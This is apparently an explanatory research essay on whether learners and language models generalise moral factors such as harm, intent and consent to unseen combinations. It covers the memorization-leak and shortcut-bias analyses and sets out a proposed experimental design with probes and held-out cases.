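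So the learner must have seen the gating factor work somewhere before it can show the effect in a new setting. The seven cases of Ana and Ben it has seen contain every pair of factors, so it can use the terms for single factors and pairs to get within a point of the right rating for the eighth. Such a learner cannot tell whether the operation performed is the one the patient agreed to, because it can rate a new pair of operations only by adding two scores.

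The table assumes that the representation has one component for harm that all the settings share. Suppose instead that it has separate components for blows and published letters. A blow scores −6 without consent and 0 with it, and publishing someone's letters without consent scores −3. If the learner fits these cases with a sum, consent contributes +6, so publishing the letters with consent scores −3 + 6 = 3, better than doing nothing. A general factor for harm allows the gating effect to carry over, but proponents of the third view question whether such general factors exist.

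### Two ways to miss a solvable case

Even when the theorem allows a correct answer, ordinary training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two reasons, which they call memorization leak and shortcut bias. They don't discuss morality, so the moral examples below are invented.

A memorization leak occurs when a learner attributes part of one component's effect to a whole combination. Suppose an act can affect both Ana and Ben, each effect ranges from −4 to 4, and the correct verdict is their sum. In training, every act affects at most one of them. An act that harms only Ana by 3 activates one unit for that harm and another for the exact combination "Ana −3, Ben 0". Training divides the score of −3 between the two units according to how strongly the representation encodes each. If the unit for the single harm is twice as strong, it gets −2 and the combination unit gets −1. The same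 happens for Ben. When a new act harms both by 3, the unit for that combination is untrained, so the learner adds only the two single-harm scores and outputs −4 instead of −6.

In general, the learner's answer to such a sum is the correct answer multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here S is the strength of each single component, scaled so that the strengths of the two components and their combination add up to 1, and p is the number of values for which training includes every pairing. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1 (only the value 0), so m = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If training included every pairing for five values, m would be about 0.91 and the answer would be about −5.5. More varied training therefore reduces the leak without removing it. An experimenter who saw −4 might report an interaction of 2 between the harms, when the learner is only adding weights that are too small.

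Shortcut bias occurs when something in the training set predicts the verdict but isn't the reason for it. Suppose a doctor may treat a conscious patient only if the patient has signed a form, and an unconscious patient only if the treatment is urgent. The training set omits the last column.

| | Signed, urgent | Signed, not urgent | Not signed, not urgent | Not signed, urgent (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
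| Conscious | permissible | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Unconscious | permissible | wrong | wrong | permissible |

The rule "conscious means permissible, unconscious means wrong" gives the correct answer in four of the six training cases. A learner can rely on this rule and memorise the two exceptions. It then gets both unseen cases incorrect, even though the training cases contain every pair that the correct rule needs. It labels treating a conscious patient who hasn't signed as permissible, and emergency treatment of an unconscious patient as wrong. A score below chance on the unseen cases is therefore a useful warning sign of such a shortcut, since guessing would get about half of them right.

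### When the representation changes as well

The theorem covers learners with fixed representations, but a language model changes its hidden states during training. If it develops a feature for "harm without consent" or a step that compares two operations, the theorem's limits no longer apply. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained all layers of several kinds of image network, including vision transformers, on pictures of digits and objects. The networks still behaved much as the theory predicts. They underestimated new sums, and they scored below chance on the hardest version of the shortcut problem. But a kernel model can in principle solve these tasks, so the experiments don't show that networks are unable to solve tasks a kernel model can't. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave tests on large language models to later work.

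The theorem is most relevant to probes, because a probe is a linear readout of fixed hidden states. If a probe trained on seven cases to predict verdicts fails on the eighth, the failure may come from the probe alone, and the model's later layers may judge the case correctly. A test should therefore use probes to check whether the model recognises the factors and take the verdict from the model's answer.

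### A test with moral cases

A single search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no published study that keeps combinations of moral factors out of a language model's training and then tests the model on them. Reblitz-Richardson used dilemmas that combine two foundations, but did not keep any combinations out of training. Liga and colleagues open with the example of stealing medicine for a dying child, which combines a wrong with a good reason, but their main experiments don't test such combinations. Guarini's small networks had already been trained on the relevant pairings.

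The kernel theorem suggests how to choose the cases. Researchers could write stories that vary harm, intent and consent in ten settings, from sparring to the publication of private letters. In seven settings, the model would train on all eight combinations of these factors. In the other three, harms to which the person consented would appear only in the test. The training cases for those three settings would also need to include harms that are permissible for another reason, such as blameless accidents. Otherwise the model could fit those cases perfectly by learning the shortcut "harm here is always wrong".

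A second group of models would train without consented harm in any setting. If these models still judged consented harms correctly, they must have learned from pretraining text that consent cancels harm, because their training cases would contain no evidence of it. Researchers could also vary the number of consented harms in training, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump". A model that learns a general rule should improve suddenly across all settings, while one that learns case by case should improve slowly.

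Pretraining is the main difficulty. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call it combination leakage when a model has already met the supposedly new combinations in its pretraining text. No commercial chatbot can be new to boxing. There are at least three ways to reduce the problem:

- **Train a small model from scratch** on text without the held-out combinations. This gives the most control, but the model may be too weak to understand realistic stories.
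- **Remove the combinations from a large model's pretraining text** and train it again. This is expensive, and a filter that removes stories about boxing may miss a passing remark about a friendly wrestling match.
- **Invent the moral rules.** In a fictional society, moving a neighbour's boundary stone might be an offence unless the neighbour has tied a blue thread to it. The model can't have read about this combination, but it may treat the task as a logic puzzle instead of a moral question.

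Xu and colleagues propose a test that needs no held-out cases. They show the model every example and ask it to write a short program that reproduces them. If the model has found the pattern, it writes a compact rule. Otherwise, it lists the examples or makes errors. In their task, each letter of a four-letter string controls four squares of a grid. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model, scored about 96 out of 100 when each letter controlled a row but less than 1 when each controlled four random squares. A moral version could show whether a model can state the rule for consent, but the model may still not follow that rule when judging a story.

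The researchers would need to measure both the hidden states and the verdicts. Probes trained on familiar cases would show whether the model also represents harm, intent and consent in the new ones. To test additivity, the researchers would compare the hidden state of each new case with the sum of its factors' vectors, using shuffled labels as a baseline. They could also train an operator to predict the change that consent makes in familiar settings, then test it in the new ones. Removing the consent direction would show whether the verdict depends on it. Graded verdicts, collected with several wordings, would give the interaction between harm and consent in each setting. With the scores used above, this interaction is 6 for a full gate.

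| View | Hidden states in a new setting | Interaction in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Factors add up | Close to the sum of the factors' vectors | 0 |
| Factors change one another's effect | Probes recognise each factor, and one rule predicts what consent changes | The value that the rule gives |
| There are no stable factors | Directions for the factors may shift between settings | The value in the most similar familiar setting |

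The last two views predict the same verdicts if consent cancels harm in every familiar setting, so the training cases should include a setting where it doesn't, such as a fatal duel. The researchers could write down a rule in advance, for example that consent cancels only harms that heal, and test the model on a duel with blunted swords. The rule predicts an interaction of 6 because bruises heal, while the similarity view predicts about 0 because the story closely resembles the fatal duel. The researchers would also have to fix the list of factors before the test, so that nobody can add "harm without consent" afterwards.

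A result of 4 would be harder to interpret. The model might have learned that consent cancels only part of the wrong, or it might have learned the full gate and lost some of it to a memorization leak. Repeating the experiment with more training settings would help separate these explanations. If the leak works for gating factors as it does for sums, adding settings should raise the result towards 6 for a model that learned the full gate, but leave it near 4 for one that learned partial cancellation.
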